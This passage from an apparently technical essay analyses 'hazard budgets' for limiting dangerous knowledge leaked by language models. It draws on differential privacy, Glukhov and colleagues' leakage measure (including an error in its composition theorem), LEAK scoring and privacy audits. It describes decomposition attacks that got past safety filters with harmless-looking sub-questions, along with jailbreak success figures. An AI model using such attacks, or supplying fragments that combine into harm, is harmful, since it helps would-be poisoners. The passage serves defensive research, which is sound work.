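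Something similar seems to happen in practice. Cohen describes VA3, an attack on image models with this kind of protection, in which the attacker samples repeatedly and keeps the closest match. This raised the chance of a copy from 0.40% to 13.64% with ordinary captions as prompts, and from 8.52% to 77.36% with prompts written for the attack. Cohen treats this as strong evidence rather than proof, because the attackers changed the original algorithm in a way that may matter.

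Cohen proposes protecting only "blameless" users, who would be very unlikely to copy a work if they used a model that had never had access to it. That suits an author worried about accidental plagiarism, but it doesn't help with a poisoner, who is trying to get the forbidden material.

### Finding a model that lacks the hazard

The most direct way to get a reference model is to filter hazardous subjects out of the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes this filtering to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The filtered model is the one released in that setting, whereas a hazard budget would use it only for comparison while customers talked to an unfiltered model.

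If the filtered model is as good as the unfiltered one at everything harmless, the provider could offer the filtered model and would need no budget. The comparison is only worthwhile if the unfiltered model does something useful that the filtered one can't, and that difference then uses up part of the budget of bits. Some of the difference may be general skill. In a toy character-sequence task, Emde and colleagues found that a small model trained only on the permitted task produced a valid sequence 60–67% of the time, compared with 91–93% for the general model. But for the nurse who asks about a toxic chemical, the useful difference is the hazardous knowledge itself.

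Filtering may also miss some hazardous material. Vyas and colleagues suggest training a safe model on a small "golden dataset" in which someone has checked that every item is licensed or free of copyright. Cohen objects that even this may not be safe, because a licensed parody can contain parts of an unlicensed original. Similarly, a dangerous temperature might get through the filter in a patent for a harmless product. Vyas and colleagues also suggest training the safe model only on data from before the protected work existed. This could work for a software flaw discovered last month, but not for chemistry that has been in libraries for a century.

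Even a perfect filter removes only what documents state, and a capable model may be able to work out the missing fact. Suppose the filter removes the temperature of a process, but the filtered model infers it from general chemistry and answers 180 degrees 90% of the time. If the unfiltered model always answers 180, that answer uses log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, of the budget, so the questioner learns the temperature while the budget hardly changes. If the filtered model can reconstruct the whole procedure, both models may give it equally often, in which case giving it uses none of the budget.

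The inequality remains true in these cases, but it only means that the provider's model is at most 2^k times as likely as the reference model to produce the hazard. That gives little protection if the reference model is dangerous. The provider therefore also needs a limit on s(E), the reference model's own chance of revealing the hazard, that holds even for the most skilful questioner. Testing can find prompts that succeed, but it can't prove that there are none.

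The provider also faces a trade-off when choosing the reference model. A weak model is less likely to infer the hazard, but it differs from the provider's model in so many other ways that even harmless replies use up a lot of the privacy budget. A stronger model reduces this problem but is more likely to work out the dangerous replies. As models get better at reasoning, it probably becomes harder to find one that matches the provider's model in general ability but can't infer the hazard.

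One way around this is to use a model that is already public as the reference, instead of looking for an ignorant one. The comparison then measures how much the provider's model adds to what anyone can download. A provider can reasonably limit that amount without claiming that the reference model is safe. The same reply would still score 4 bits for a chemist who owns the right handbook and for a beginner who has never seen one, because the calculation compares two models and does not include what the questioner already knows.

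## A direct limit on what a questioner learns

Two people can learn very different amounts from the same reply, so a provider might want to limit how much the questioner's beliefs change. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, which Glukhov and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2025, proposes measuring how far a model's replies raise a questioner's belief in dangerous answers and capping the average rise for every prompt and every plausible questioner. This is probably the closest match to what a hazard budget should control. But nobody knows how to calculate the cap for a real model, and the paper's theorem for adding up leakage over several replies is false as stated.

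### Impermissible information leakage

The framework starts with a malicious question, such as what temperature a dangerous process runs at, and a set A of impermissible answers, which are those that would be dangerous to know together with the question. A might contain a single number for the temperature question, or every string that includes a working program for a malware request.

The questioner has a prior p(a) for each possible answer a, and a new belief p(a | h) after reading the replies h. Glukhov and colleagues define the impermissible information leakage from those replies as

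leakage = Σ p(a | h) · ln( p(a | h) / p(a) ), summed over the answers a in A.

Suppose A contains only 180 degrees, and the replies raise the questioner's belief in it from 10% to 90%. The leakage is 0.9 · ln 9, or 1.98 nats. The logarithm alone would be the same for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, which is also a ninefold increase. Multiplying by the final belief reduces the leakage for that smaller rise to 0.02 nats, which makes sense because someone who is 0.9% sure of a temperature can't do much with it.

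Leakage can also be negative. A reply that lowers belief in 180 degrees from 50% to 25% has a leakage of −0.17 nats. Beliefs about answers outside A don't count. If a reply convinces a poisoner that the process runs at some harmless temperature, mutual information may be large, but impermissible leakage is zero.

The expected leakage is the average over all the replies the system might give. Glukhov and colleagues call a system an ε-information censorship mechanism if

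expected leakage from one reply ≤ ε, for every prompt and every prior in Φ,

where Φ is the collection of priors that the provider chooses to consider. A stricter version caps the expected leakage from any k replies together. Although the symbol is the same, this ε is not the one in differential privacy (DP). It is a worst case over prompts and questioners but only an average over replies.

The average also depends on whose probabilities it uses. Suppose the correct temperature is 180 degrees, the model always gives it, and the questioner's prior for it is 10%. Under the model's probabilities, the expected leakage is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. But before asking, the questioner sees only a 10% chance of hearing "180 degrees", which makes the expected leakage 0.23 nats. The definition uses the system's own probabilities, but the proofs hold only if those match the questioner's expectations.

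### The experiment

Glukhov and colleagues tested how much hazardous knowledge gets past existing safeguards. They took multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public dataset that stands in for hazardous knowledge, and kept the 126 on biology, 283 on chemistry and 335 on computer security that at least one of two automatic safety filters flagged as dangerous. The filters would block any of these questions if someone asked it directly.

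A small language model served as the questioner. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to the correct option before and after it sent up to six prompts to a larger model. They paired three small models with four larger ones. Filters checked every prompt and reply, and the small model received nothing when a filter rejected either one.

In the new attack, the small model sends harmless-looking questions related to the forbidden one and combines the replies. Glukhov and colleagues compared the attack with PAIR, a jailbreaking method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to get past a model's safeguards.

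The new attack leaked more on average than PAIR, corrected more of the small models' wrong answers and triggered the filters less often. On one biology question, it raised the probability that the small model assigned to the correct option from 10% to 98.5%, a leakage of 2.25 nats. PAIR raised it to 80%, a leakage of 1.66 nats. In an earlier, smaller version of the experiment, Glukhov and colleagues reported an average leakage of 0.95 for the new attack and 0.43 for PAIR on 35 biology questions with one of the small models.

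One of the larger models had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Unlearning reduced its score on WMDP from 66% to 37.5%, and its score on a general test, MMLU, from 82.4% to 76%. The attack was still about as effective, perhaps because many of the harmless facts it relied on remained in the model.

A rise in belief doesn't prove that the information came from the larger model. In *A False Sense of Safety*, a first version of the work, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) also had one small model play both roles. It gave relevant answers to 8 of 30 dangerous questions when asked directly, and to 26 after asking itself simpler questions. When a much larger, safety-trained model answered the simpler questions, the figure was 27. Most of the gain therefore came from breaking the problem into parts. The leakage measured in the later experiment may also include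 some of this effect.

The figures could also be too low, because the small models often asked questions without the context needed to answer them, particularly in computer security. A more capable questioner would probably have extracted more.

### Answering one prompt in 2,000

To keep leakage under the cap, Glukhov and colleagues adapt randomised response, an old survey technique. The system returns the model's real reply with probability t and otherwise returns a safe reply, such as an empty string. They set

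t = ε / (the worst expected leakage from one real reply),

or t = 1 if the ratio is above 1. An empty string leaks nothing, so the expected leakage is at most t times the worst case, which is ε.

Suppose the worst answer leaks 2 nats, and the provider wants 100 answers to leak at most 0.1 nats in total. If leakage adds up, each answer may leak 0.001 nats, so t = 0.001/2 = 0.0005, which means the system gives a real answer to one prompt in 2,000.

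Empty replies reveal nothing only if the decision to withhold an answer does not depend on what the answer is. The calculation also assumes that the model itself never returns a safe reply, since a refusal can reveal the answer too.

A poisoner who sends the same prompt 100 times has a 4.9% chance of getting at least one real reply, and that reply leaks the full 2 nats. A real reply is exactly what the model would have said without protection, whereas the hospital's randomised response may report something false about Alice. If that reply reveals the answer, the mechanism resembles "name and shame" and has no finite ε in the DP sense.

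If safe replies are worthless to legitimate users, the system's expected usefulness to them is t times what it was before. With t = 0.0005, a nurse gets an answer to one question in 2,000 on average. The same rate applies to someone who wants a bread recipe, because t depends on the worst prompt anyone could send.

*A False Sense of Safety* notes that a provider could limit the damage by working out which prompts don't need the mechanism. That would help the baker, but the provider would have to recognise every prompt that could contribute to a dangerous answer, including the one about the melting point of an alloy.

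### How useful any such system can be

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit on usefulness that applies to every ε-information censorship mechanism. Let U be the answer that a legitimate user wants and C the answer to a malicious question. The information the user gains about U, measured as mutual information, is at most

ε + H(U | C) + (what the reply reveals about C through answers outside A).

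H(U | C) is the uncertainty the user would still have about U if they knew C. The inequality holds for every malicious question and every prior in Φ, so the limit is the smallest total that any combination of question and prior gives.

Suppose a nurse wants to know the highest safe dose of a drug, and there are 16 equally likely values, or 2.77 nats of uncertainty. The lethal dose is the answer to a malicious question, and knowing it would narrow the safe dose to two values, or 0.69 nats. If the provider treats every candidate for the lethal dose as impermissible, the last term is zero. The nurse can then gain at most 0.69 nats plus ε, about a quarter of what they need. A nurse who asks for the lethal dose to stay well below it can gain at most ε.

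Knowing the temperature of a dangerous process does not reduce the baker's uncertainty about bread, so H(U | C) is the baker's whole uncertainty and the theorem imposes no real restriction. However, the theorem gives only an upper limit, and what a particular mechanism lets the baker learn may fall far below it, as it does for randomised response with a single t.

The last term allows a reply to be somewhat useful when it makes the questioner more confident of a permissible answer to the malicious question. Glukhov and colleagues think this may be hard to arrange, and it's unlikely to help the nurse much.

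### Finding the worst prompt

To set t, the provider needs the largest expected leakage over all prompts and all priors in Φ. Glukhov and colleagues work with one reply at a time because, as they acknowledge, searching over every set of k prompts is too complex. Even for one reply, the calculation is infeasible, because there are about 10^2,500 possible prompts of 500 tokens. For each prompt, the provider would have to average over a similar number of replies and work out what a questioner with each prior in Φ would conclude from each reply.

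Testing can only give a lower bound on the maximum leakage. Suppose the most revealing prompt that testers find leaks 2 nats, but one they missed leaks 4. With t = 0.0005, an answer to the second prompt has an expected leakage of 0.002 nats, twice the intended cap, and the provider could not tell this from the test results.

*A False Sense of Safety* suggests a substitute when the maximum takes too much computation. The provider can divide ε by the questioner's total uncertainty about the impermissible answers, since no reply can leak more than that. For the ten-step procedure, the total uncertainty is 40 bits, or 27.7 nats. With ε = 0.001, the system would answer about one prompt in 28,000. The provider would still need to know the prior.

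Enforcing a limit is easier when the secret is in a known document. The leakage ledger in *Answer-Only Disclosure* tracks one private document, so it doesn't require a search for the worst prompt. Useful answers still tend to need large budgets, and the median answer used 10 nats. A budget of 16 nats can't guarantee protection for a six-digit code, which contains only 13.8 nats, although the system didn't reveal the code in any of 48 tests at that budget. Hazardous knowledge is spread throughout a model's training data, so the provider has no single document to track.

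### Choosing the priors

The worst case also depends on who is in Φ. If 16 temperatures are equally likely, the reply "40 degrees above the melting point of the alloy" leaks ln 16, or 2.77 nats, to a metallurgist who knows the melting point, but almost nothing to a beginner.

If Φ includes metallurgists, t has to be small enough for them, and beginners get equally few answers. If Φ leaves metallurgists out, the guarantee doesn't apply to them or to any beginner who looks up the melting point.

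If every possible prior is allowed, the worst-case leakage has no upper limit. A questioner who gives the correct temperature a one-in-a-million chance and then becomes certain of it gains 13.8 nats. With a prior of one in a trillion, the gain is 27.6 nats. As the prior approaches zero, the leakage keeps growing and t falls to zero.

The limit is finite if leakage is averaged using the questioner's own expectations, because a questioner who gives an answer a tiny prior probability hardly expects to hear it. The expected leakage from a single impermissible answer is then at most 1/e, or about 0.37 nats. But if every prior is allowed, even a bread recipe can reach this limit. As in the example of Terry Gross's height, the questioner may have a hint that connects the secret to something harmless. A questioner who knows that the process runs at 180 degrees if and only if a certain loaf needs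 ten grams of salt can work out the temperature from the recipe.

*A False Sense of Safety* recommends stronger assumptions about what questioners know. It also suggests looking for "information bottlenecks", which are facts that a questioner needs but doesn't have. If every route to a hazard depended on one such fact, the provider could concentrate on protecting it.

### An error in the rule for adding

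Theorem 5.3 in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* is meant to turn the limit on one reply into a limit on many. It says that

expected leakage from k replies ≤ kε + D_2 + D_3 + … + D_k.

The extra terms allow for replies that depend on one another:

D_j = Σ p(a) · I(reply j; earlier replies | a), summed over the answers a in A,

where I is the mutual information between reply j and the earlier replies when the correct answer is a. These terms do catch the two empty replies R and S XOR R, because anyone who knows S can work out either reply from the other.

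The proof begins correctly. The leakage from two replies is the leakage from the first plus the leakage from the second given the first. It remains to show that the second of these amounts is no more than the second reply's leakage on its own plus D_2. For replies y_1 and y_2, the margin between the two sides is

Σ p(a, y_1, y_2) · ln( p(y_1, y_2) / (p(y_1) · p(y_2)) ),

summed over all pairs of replies and over the answers a in A. The theorem needs this margin to be zero or more.

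The sum covers only impermissible answers, so it can be negative. The last step of the proof treats it as the ordinary mutual information between the two replies, which is never negative. It would equal that mutual information if it covered every possible answer.

A small example, which is not in the paper, shows that the theorem itself fails. Suppose a questioner thinks there is a 10% chance that a process runs at 180 degrees, the only impermissible answer. The system gives two replies of one bit each. The bits are independent if the answer is 180 and always equal if it isn't. In both cases, each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

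| The two bits | Chance if the answer is 180 | Chance if it isn't | Overall chance | Belief in 180 afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal | 50% | 100% | 95% | 5.3% |
| Different | 50% | 0% | 5% | 100% |

Each bit alone is a fair coin toss whatever the answer is, so it leaks nothing and ε = 0. D_2 is also zero, because the bits are independent when the answer is 180. The theorem therefore says that the two bits together leak nothing. But the questioner becomes certain whenever the bits differ. The expected leakage is

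0.05 · 1 · ln(1/0.1) + 0.95 · 0.053 · ln(0.053/0.1) = 0.115 − 0.032 = 0.083 nats.

The margin in the proof is −0.083 nats, so the theorem falls short by exactly 0.083 nats. Summed over all answers, the margin would be +0.49 nats.

More pairs make the failure worse. If the system gives ten such pairs, each drawn independently, the theorem's limit is still zero. But if the process does run at 180 degrees, the questioner has a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one unequal pair and so becoming certain. Randomised response wouldn't prevent this if all the system's replies were of this kind, because the worst leakage from a single reply would be zero, so t would be 1 and the system would send every reply.

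Ordinary answers can cause the same problem. Glukhov and colleagues say that leakage could simply add up when there is a single true answer and it determines every reply. Suppose a process runs at 160, 180 or 200 degrees, all equally likely, and only 180 is impermissible. One reply reveals whether the temperature is 160, and another reveals whether it is 200. Each has an expected leakage of 0.135 nats, and D_2 is zero, so the theorem bounds their combined leakage at 0.27 nats. The actual leakage is 0.366 nats. Ruling out the second wrong answer leaks more than ruling out the first, because it takes the questioner from 50% to certainty.

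The error has been in the work since its first version, from July 2024. Glukhov and colleagues last revised the preprint on 30 October 2024, according to its submission history, and there seems to be no published correction. ML Anthology's author listing, *Glukhov, David*, shows no follow-up to the ICLR paper. The error affects only the rule for combining replies, not the experiment, the defence for a single reply or the limit on usefulness.

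### Two possible repairs

One repair is to use ordinary mutual information throughout and count what the questioner learns about every answer, including permissible ones. *Pufferfish Privacy* (Nuradha and Goldfeld, 2022), which inspired the theorem, measures leakage this way and proves a composition result for it.

With this change, the limit holds in the two-bit example. The pair leaks 0.186 bits, and the dependence term is 0.9 bits. But the questioner started with only 0.469 bits of uncertainty about whether the answer is 180, so a limit of 0.9 bits offers no protection. The provider would also have to count replies against the privacy budget even when people learn only about permissible answers from them, which the original definition avoided.

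For the other repair, the provider could follow DP accounting and require the cap of ε to hold from every state of belief that earlier replies might produce. Each reply would then leak at most ε given the earlier ones, so k replies would leak at most kε, with no dependence terms. This would also cover a questioner who writes each prompt after reading the previous reply. Theorem 5.3 assumes a fixed list of prompts, although the attacker in the experiment writes later questions after seeing earlier answers.

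Under this stricter rule, the system in the two-bit example no longer qualifies for ε = 0. A questioner who has seen the first bit knows what the second must be if the answer isn't 180, so the second bit has an expected leakage of 0.083 nats.

But Φ then has to include everything a questioner could learn from the model along the way, such as the melting point of every alloy it can describe. A provider can't exclude metallurgists from Φ if a beginner can learn metallurgy from the provider's own model in another conversation.

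*Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) finds a similar difficulty in privacy guarantees that restrict the questioner's priors. It constructs a mechanism that satisfies such a guarantee with a finite ε but reveals the secret after three runs on average. If the guarantee has to hold for all priors, it becomes DP, and the losses from separate runs can be safely added. A provider with a hazard budget faces the same choice, because a narrow Φ allows more real answers whose leakage may not add safely, while a Φ wide enough for safe addition may make the worst case so large that the system almost never answers.

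## Why equal leakage can mean unequal harm

Even if a provider could calculate exactly how each reply changes a questioner's beliefs, it would be measuring information, while a hazard budget is meant to limit harm. A poisoner may learn a great deal about a process from one reply and be no closer to a poison, while another reply may supply a single small fact they needed to proceed.

### Six steps

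Suppose a dangerous procedure has six steps, and nobody can do any harm with it unless they know all six. If the full harm is 1, the harm from knowing five steps is 0, the same as from knowing none. A provider that answers questions about one step at a time has to decide how much of its budget each answer uses.

The provider could score each answer by the harm it adds to the answers before it. If the harm requires all six steps, the first five answers score 0 and the sixth scores 1. This is accurate for a questioner who began with nothing and has no other source. But the provider reveals five steps before its total rises, and the questioner may find the sixth in a library. Two companies that use this rule can also bring about the full harm while both their totals stay at 0, if one explains steps one to three and the other explains steps four to six.

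Dividing the charge equally assigns 1/6 to each answer. This is also the average charge over all 720 orders in which someone could ask about the steps, since each step comes last in 120 of them. With a budget of 1/2, the provider would stop after three answers, which is safe as long as every questioner lacks at least four steps. But a questioner who lacks only step four gets everything they need from one answer, with a charge of 1/6.

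A worst-case bound has to cover that questioner too. The equivalent of sensitivity here is the most that one answer can add to the harm, whatever the questioner already knows:

max over K of [ harm(K and the new step) − harm(K) ] = 1,

where K is any set of steps that the questioner may already have. The maximum is 1 for every step, because some questioner may already hold the other five. These charges do add up safely, since the harm from several answers can't exceed their sum. But a budget of one full harm permits one answer, and any smaller budget permits none.

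Harm has a finite worst-case sensitivity, but it is too large to use because a single answer can take the harm from zero to its maximum. By contrast, one patient hardly changes a hospital's count.

Treating harm as a matter of degree doesn't help much. Suppose a questioner knows none of the steps but can guess each one from 16 equally likely options. Every answer then leaks exactly 4 bits.

| Answers received | Total leakage in bits | Chance of having the whole procedure |
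|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 16.8 million |
| 1 | 4 | 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 8 | 1 in 65,536 |
| 3 | 12 | 1 in 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 in 256 |
| 5 | 20 | 1 in 16 |
| 6 | 24 | Certain |

The first answer raises the chance of success by less than one in a million, and the sixth raises it by 94 percentage points. That is about a million times as much harm for the same leakage. A cap of 20 bits would limit this questioner to a 1 in 16 chance of success, but someone who already knew five steps would need only 4 bits to succeed.

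### What one bit is worth

Suppose someone has two versions of a step, thinks each is equally likely to be right, and asks a model which one works. The answer gives them one bit of information. If testing a version takes five minutes, that bit saves them at most five minutes. If each test takes three months and uses materials that are hard to replace, the same bit may decide whether the project succeeds. If they instead ask which of two firms first sold the equipment, the bit they get is probably useless to them.

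Confirmation can matter most to someone who is already fairly sure, which is when it leaks least. Under Glukhov and colleagues' measure, impermissible information leakage, a reply that raises a questioner's belief in the correct temperature from 1% to 10% leaks 0.1 · ln 10, or 0.23 nats. A reply that takes a questioner from 90% sure to certain leaks ln(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats. If a poisoner won't risk an attempt until they are 95% sure, only the second reply leads to any harm, although it leaks less than half as much. g-leakage can account for this because its gain functions cover an attacker who "gets punished for guessing wrongly" (*An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow*, 2018), but the provider would have to know what each questioner stands to lose.

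### Answers that save work

A count of leaked bits also doesn't measure how much an answer helps with reasoning. RSA encryption relies on how hard it is to find the two prime factors of a very large number. RSA-896 is a public challenge number with 270 digits. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) prints the number's two 135-digit factors, which Weis found with Anthropic's Claude on 19 September 2026. The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). That is equivalent to running about 1,100 GPUs, the chips that also run AI models, for all ten days.

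The number was already public and has only one pair of prime factors, so an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power could work them out immediately. Disclosing the factors therefore conveys 0 bits to that reasoner, but it saves anyone else 30 GPU-years of computation, and they can check the answer with one multiplication.

Telling the ideal reasoner the factors of a known number conveys 0 bits, but the work this saves a real reasoner varies enormously from one number to another. Any phone can find that 1,022,117 is 1,009 × 1,013, so being told the factors saves almost no work. For larger numbers, the saving depends on the best factoring methods available. AI agents at Google DeepMind recently made 1,024-bit RSA keys cheaper to attack, while keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

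*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure of information that takes computing power into account. One example in the paper is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. Under the data processing inequality, a standard result, no calculation on the messages can increase that information, yet people learn more from the decrypted text than from the encrypted messages.

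Their measure starts with a set V of the prediction methods that an observer is able to use. For a reply X and an unknown answer Y,

V-information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y) is the lowest average error any method in V achieves when predicting Y without the reply X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with it. The error is −log of the probability the method gave to the correct answer. If V contains every possible method, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information. If V contains no method that can factor RSA-896, its methods can learn almost nothing about the factors from the number alone, so a reply that states them provides hundreds of bits.

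This is closer to what a provider needs, but it makes the worst case harder to define. In most security problems, the provider can be cautious by assuming the most powerful attacker. Here a very powerful questioner would have worked out the factors anyway, so the provider would deduct nothing from the privacy budget for an answer that saves everyone else years of work. If the provider assumes a weak questioner instead, it deducts nothing for a coded reply that only a stronger questioner could break. It would have to consider many different sets V and use the largest deduction.

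*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) also objects that Shannon's theory assumes unlimited computing power. It defines epiplexity as the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, excluding whatever looks random to that observer, such as the output of a pseudorandom number generator. Epiplexity could be a good way to select training data, as the paper recommends. But it wouldn't separate dangerous lessons from harmless ones, because a clear explanation of baking may have as much structure as a clear explanation of a poison.

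Two of the earlier methods do count help with reasoning as leakage. A reference model that hadn't factored RSA-896 would almost never write its factors, so comparing against that model would give a very large leakage figure. Counting possible replies also gives a valid upper bound, but for a 135-digit number that bound is about 450 bits. Neither figure depends on how much work the answer saves.

Hazardous answers that follow from published literature are similar. Suppose a procedure has six steps, each described in a different paper somewhere among 100,000. Someone who had read all the papers and worked out how the steps fit together would learn nothing from a reply that set out the procedure. Anyone else would need about eight years of full-time work to read the papers at ten minutes each, although only trials with real people could show how much of that effort a model saves. A company that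 defends an answer by saying the information is already public treats the questioner like the person who has read everything. That defence is much stronger when a quick search finds the whole answer on one page.

Recent evidence suggests that models guard poorly against harm assembled from pieces. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models can give harmless-looking answers that are more useful for a harmful purpose when combined, and that even partial refusals can leave useful fragments. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) found that 15 leading models refused explicit harmful requests more reliably than requests whose harmful aim they had to infer from scattered pieces.

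### Scoring partial answers

Tests of jailbreaks usually count each attempt as a success or a failure, so a reply with five of the six steps an attacker needs may count the same as a refusal. In *Measuring the LEAK*, Staples, Cook and Hakak (2026) propose a finer score called LEAK, short for Level of Exposed Actionable Knowledge. It divides an attacker's goal into components and gives each a weighted score for how much of it the reply exposes.

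Staples and colleagues compared four ways of assigning the scores across five open-source models. Methods based on embeddings struggled to tell malicious content from harmless discussion, and language models acting as judges did better. In a larger test of 41 components drawn from phishing, car theft, malware and bullying, the judges distinguished components that should score high from those that should score low with 80–98% accuracy. Qwen 8B did best, at 97.56%, or 40 of the 41.

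Giving credit for partial answers can considerably change the measured success of attacks. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 22.6% of the time on a yes/no count but scored 52.7% when weighted by severity. Which figure better reflects the danger depends on what people can do with the partial answers.

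A single LEAK score for a whole goal presumably assumes that the scores for its components add up. If a goal has six equally weighted steps, a reply that gives five of them would score 83%, and a reply that gives one would score 17%. But the first reply is no use to a questioner who can't find the sixth step, and the second enables the full harm if it supplies the only step the questioner lacked. Changing the weights doesn't solve this, because every set of five steps would score 0 only if every weight were 0, and then all six steps together would also score 0.

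Weights do help when some components are more serious than others. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (2026), which studies personal data in models' written reasoning, weights each leaked item by its sensitivity because the plain leakage rate counts every item equally. An all-or-nothing score fits better when the pieces are useless separately. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies attackers who combine answers from several AI agents to infer a private fact, and one of its measures equals 1 only if every intermediate step succeeds. As a budget, though, such a score would have the same fault as charging the six answers in order, because it stays at 0 until the last piece is revealed.

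All these scores also depend on the judge that assigns them. *JADES* (2025) breaks answers down before scoring them, partly because the clutter in jailbroken replies easily misleads a judge that scores the whole reply. Gao (2026) points out in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* that an automated judge assigns the success rate in almost every paper on jailbreaks. Even the best judge in the LEAK tests got one component in 41 wrong. A questioner who can reword a request many times may find the wordings that a judge scores too low.

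### When a rough score might be enough

To decide which of two models is safer to release, or which subject to restrict first, a provider only has to rank the risks correctly. A rough additive score may be enough for that.

Suppose 600 people want to carry out the six-step procedure. Each person lacks exactly one step, and 100 people lack each step. Every step the provider reveals then enables another 100 people, so the total harm adds up even though it is all or nothing for each person. Now suppose each person lacks two steps, with every pair of steps equally common. Revealing one step enables nobody, and revealing two, three, four, five or six steps enables 40, 120, 240, 400 or 600 people, respectively. An additive score gets these amounts wrong but still ranks them correctly.

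The score ranks replies in the wrong order of harm when some steps are much harder to find than others. If 590 of the 600 people lack only step four, and two people lack each of the other five steps, then a reply that reveals only step four scores 17% and enables 590 people, while a reply that reveals the other five scores 83% and enables 10.

The ranking is useful only if the weights reflect which pieces people lack and a large share of the people who matter are only a piece or two short. A provider can ask experts which steps are hardest, but it can't easily survey poisoners about which pieces they lack. The weights also need updating when a missing piece becomes public. And the judge has to make similar errors on everything it compares, or one model may look safer just because its replies are harder to score.

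These conditions are easier to meet when harm builds up gradually. A scammer with a convincing email and a clumsy website may still fool some people, and a better website would fool more, so each component matters even without the others. An additive score may therefore suit LEAK's phishing components better than it suits a procedure that fails if a single step is missing.

To enforce a hazard budget, the provider adds up the scores of its replies and stops at a limit, so the scores must be proportional to harm as well as rank replies correctly. Suppose the harm from a reply is the square of its score. Ranking replies by score would still order them correctly by harm, but two unrelated replies that score 0.5 each would use as much of the budget as one that scores 1 while doing half as much harm in total.

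## Measuring leakage instead of proving a bound

A provider that can't prove a limit on its model's leakage could still measure the leakage by paying skilled people to try to extract hazardous knowledge and recording how much they extract. The model leaks at least that much, but someone with a better method may extract more.

Measurement gives only a lower bound on leakage, so it can show that a model exceeds its hazard budget but not that it stays within it. Researchers can get an idea of how far such a bound can fall short by measuring the leakage of a differentially private system with a proven ε and comparing the result with ε.

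### How an audit works

In a privacy audit, the auditor adds a test record, known as a canary, to the training data of some models and leaves it out of others. The auditor then looks at each trained model and guesses whether the canary was in its data. The guess depends only on the model, so the DP inequality applies to it:

Pr[guess "in" when it was in] ≤ e^ε · Pr[guess "in" when it was out] + δ.

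The probability on the left is the true positive rate, and the one on the right is the false positive rate. Rearranging gives

ε ≥ ln( (true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate ).

Suppose the auditor trains 100 models with the canary and 100 without it, and guesses "in" for 50 of the first group and 5 of the second. The ratio of these rates is 10, which suggests that ε is at least 2.3. But with samples this small, the true positive rate could be as low as 39.8% and the false positive rate as high as 11.3% at 95% confidence, so the audit supports only ε ≥ 1.26. Even if the auditor had guessed correctly all 200 times, the same calculation would give only about 3.3, so this test could not distinguish a model with ε = 10 from one with no privacy.

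Training 200 language models takes a lot of compute, so *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that needs only one. It creates 1,000 canaries, puts a random half of them in the training data, and makes 100 guesses about which ones the model saw. Under ε-DP, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), so a score too high for a given ε shows that the true ε is larger. The lower bound this method can give is also limited. With δ = 10^−5 and 99% confidence, even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would show only that ε is at least 2.99.

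### Better canaries find more leakage

Each canary consists of ordinary text followed by a secret, usually a single token. Earlier audits chose the secret at random. Panda and colleagues tried secrets to which a model would assign lower probability, including rare tokens, unlikely pairs of tokens, and new tokens that appear nowhere else in the data.

On one small model trained without DP, the new canaries raised the true positive rate from 4.2% with the old ones to 49.6%, both at a false positive rate of 1%. Ignoring sampling error, the formula gives a lower bound on ε of 1.4 with the old canaries and 3.9 with the new ones.

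They then audited GPT-2 models trained with a proven ε of 4. The table shows the average lower bound over four training set-ups.

| Type of secret | Lower bound on ε, 95% confidence | Lower bound on ε, 99% confidence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random token | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Token the model considers unlikely | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Rare token | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Unlikely pair of tokens | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| New token | 0.97 | 0.77 |

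An auditor who used only random tokens would have found almost no leakage. The new tokens are a fair test because the DP guarantee covers every possible record, however strange. Even with them, the audit can't show where the true ε lies between 0.77 and 4. Results also varied with the training schedule, from no detected leakage after 10 steps to 0.91 at 95% confidence after 100, although the proven ε was 4 both times.

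Audits are good at catching mistakes, because a measured lower bound above the proven ε means the proof or the code has an error. But a provider testing for hazardous knowledge has no proven figure to compare with, so if its testers get a result of 0.00, it can't tell whether the model is safe or the testers used the equivalent of random tokens.

### The same ε and very different memories

A provider that carefully measures leakage in one model can't always apply the result to others with the same ε, as Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Empirical Privacy Variance*. They trained language models with DP many times, changing only the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate, and adjusted the noise to keep ε the same. They discarded any model that achieved less than 90% of the best model's improvement on the task.

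One of their datasets contains invented profiles of authors, and the secret is the genre each author writes in. At ε = 8, some Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters revealed more than 80% of the genres when asked, while others revealed very few. The spread was wider for larger models, larger datasets and higher values of ε. Settings that made a model more useful often also made it memorise more.

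These results are consistent with the guarantee. An ε of 8 lets the probability of an output change by a factor of nearly 3,000, and this dataset included several paraphrases of each profile, which weakens the protection for any one fact. But the results limit what a regulator can conclude from a measurement. If a regulator tests one model at ε = 8 and finds little memorisation, another model with a smaller ε and different settings may still memorise more.

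### Why more testing doesn't produce a proof

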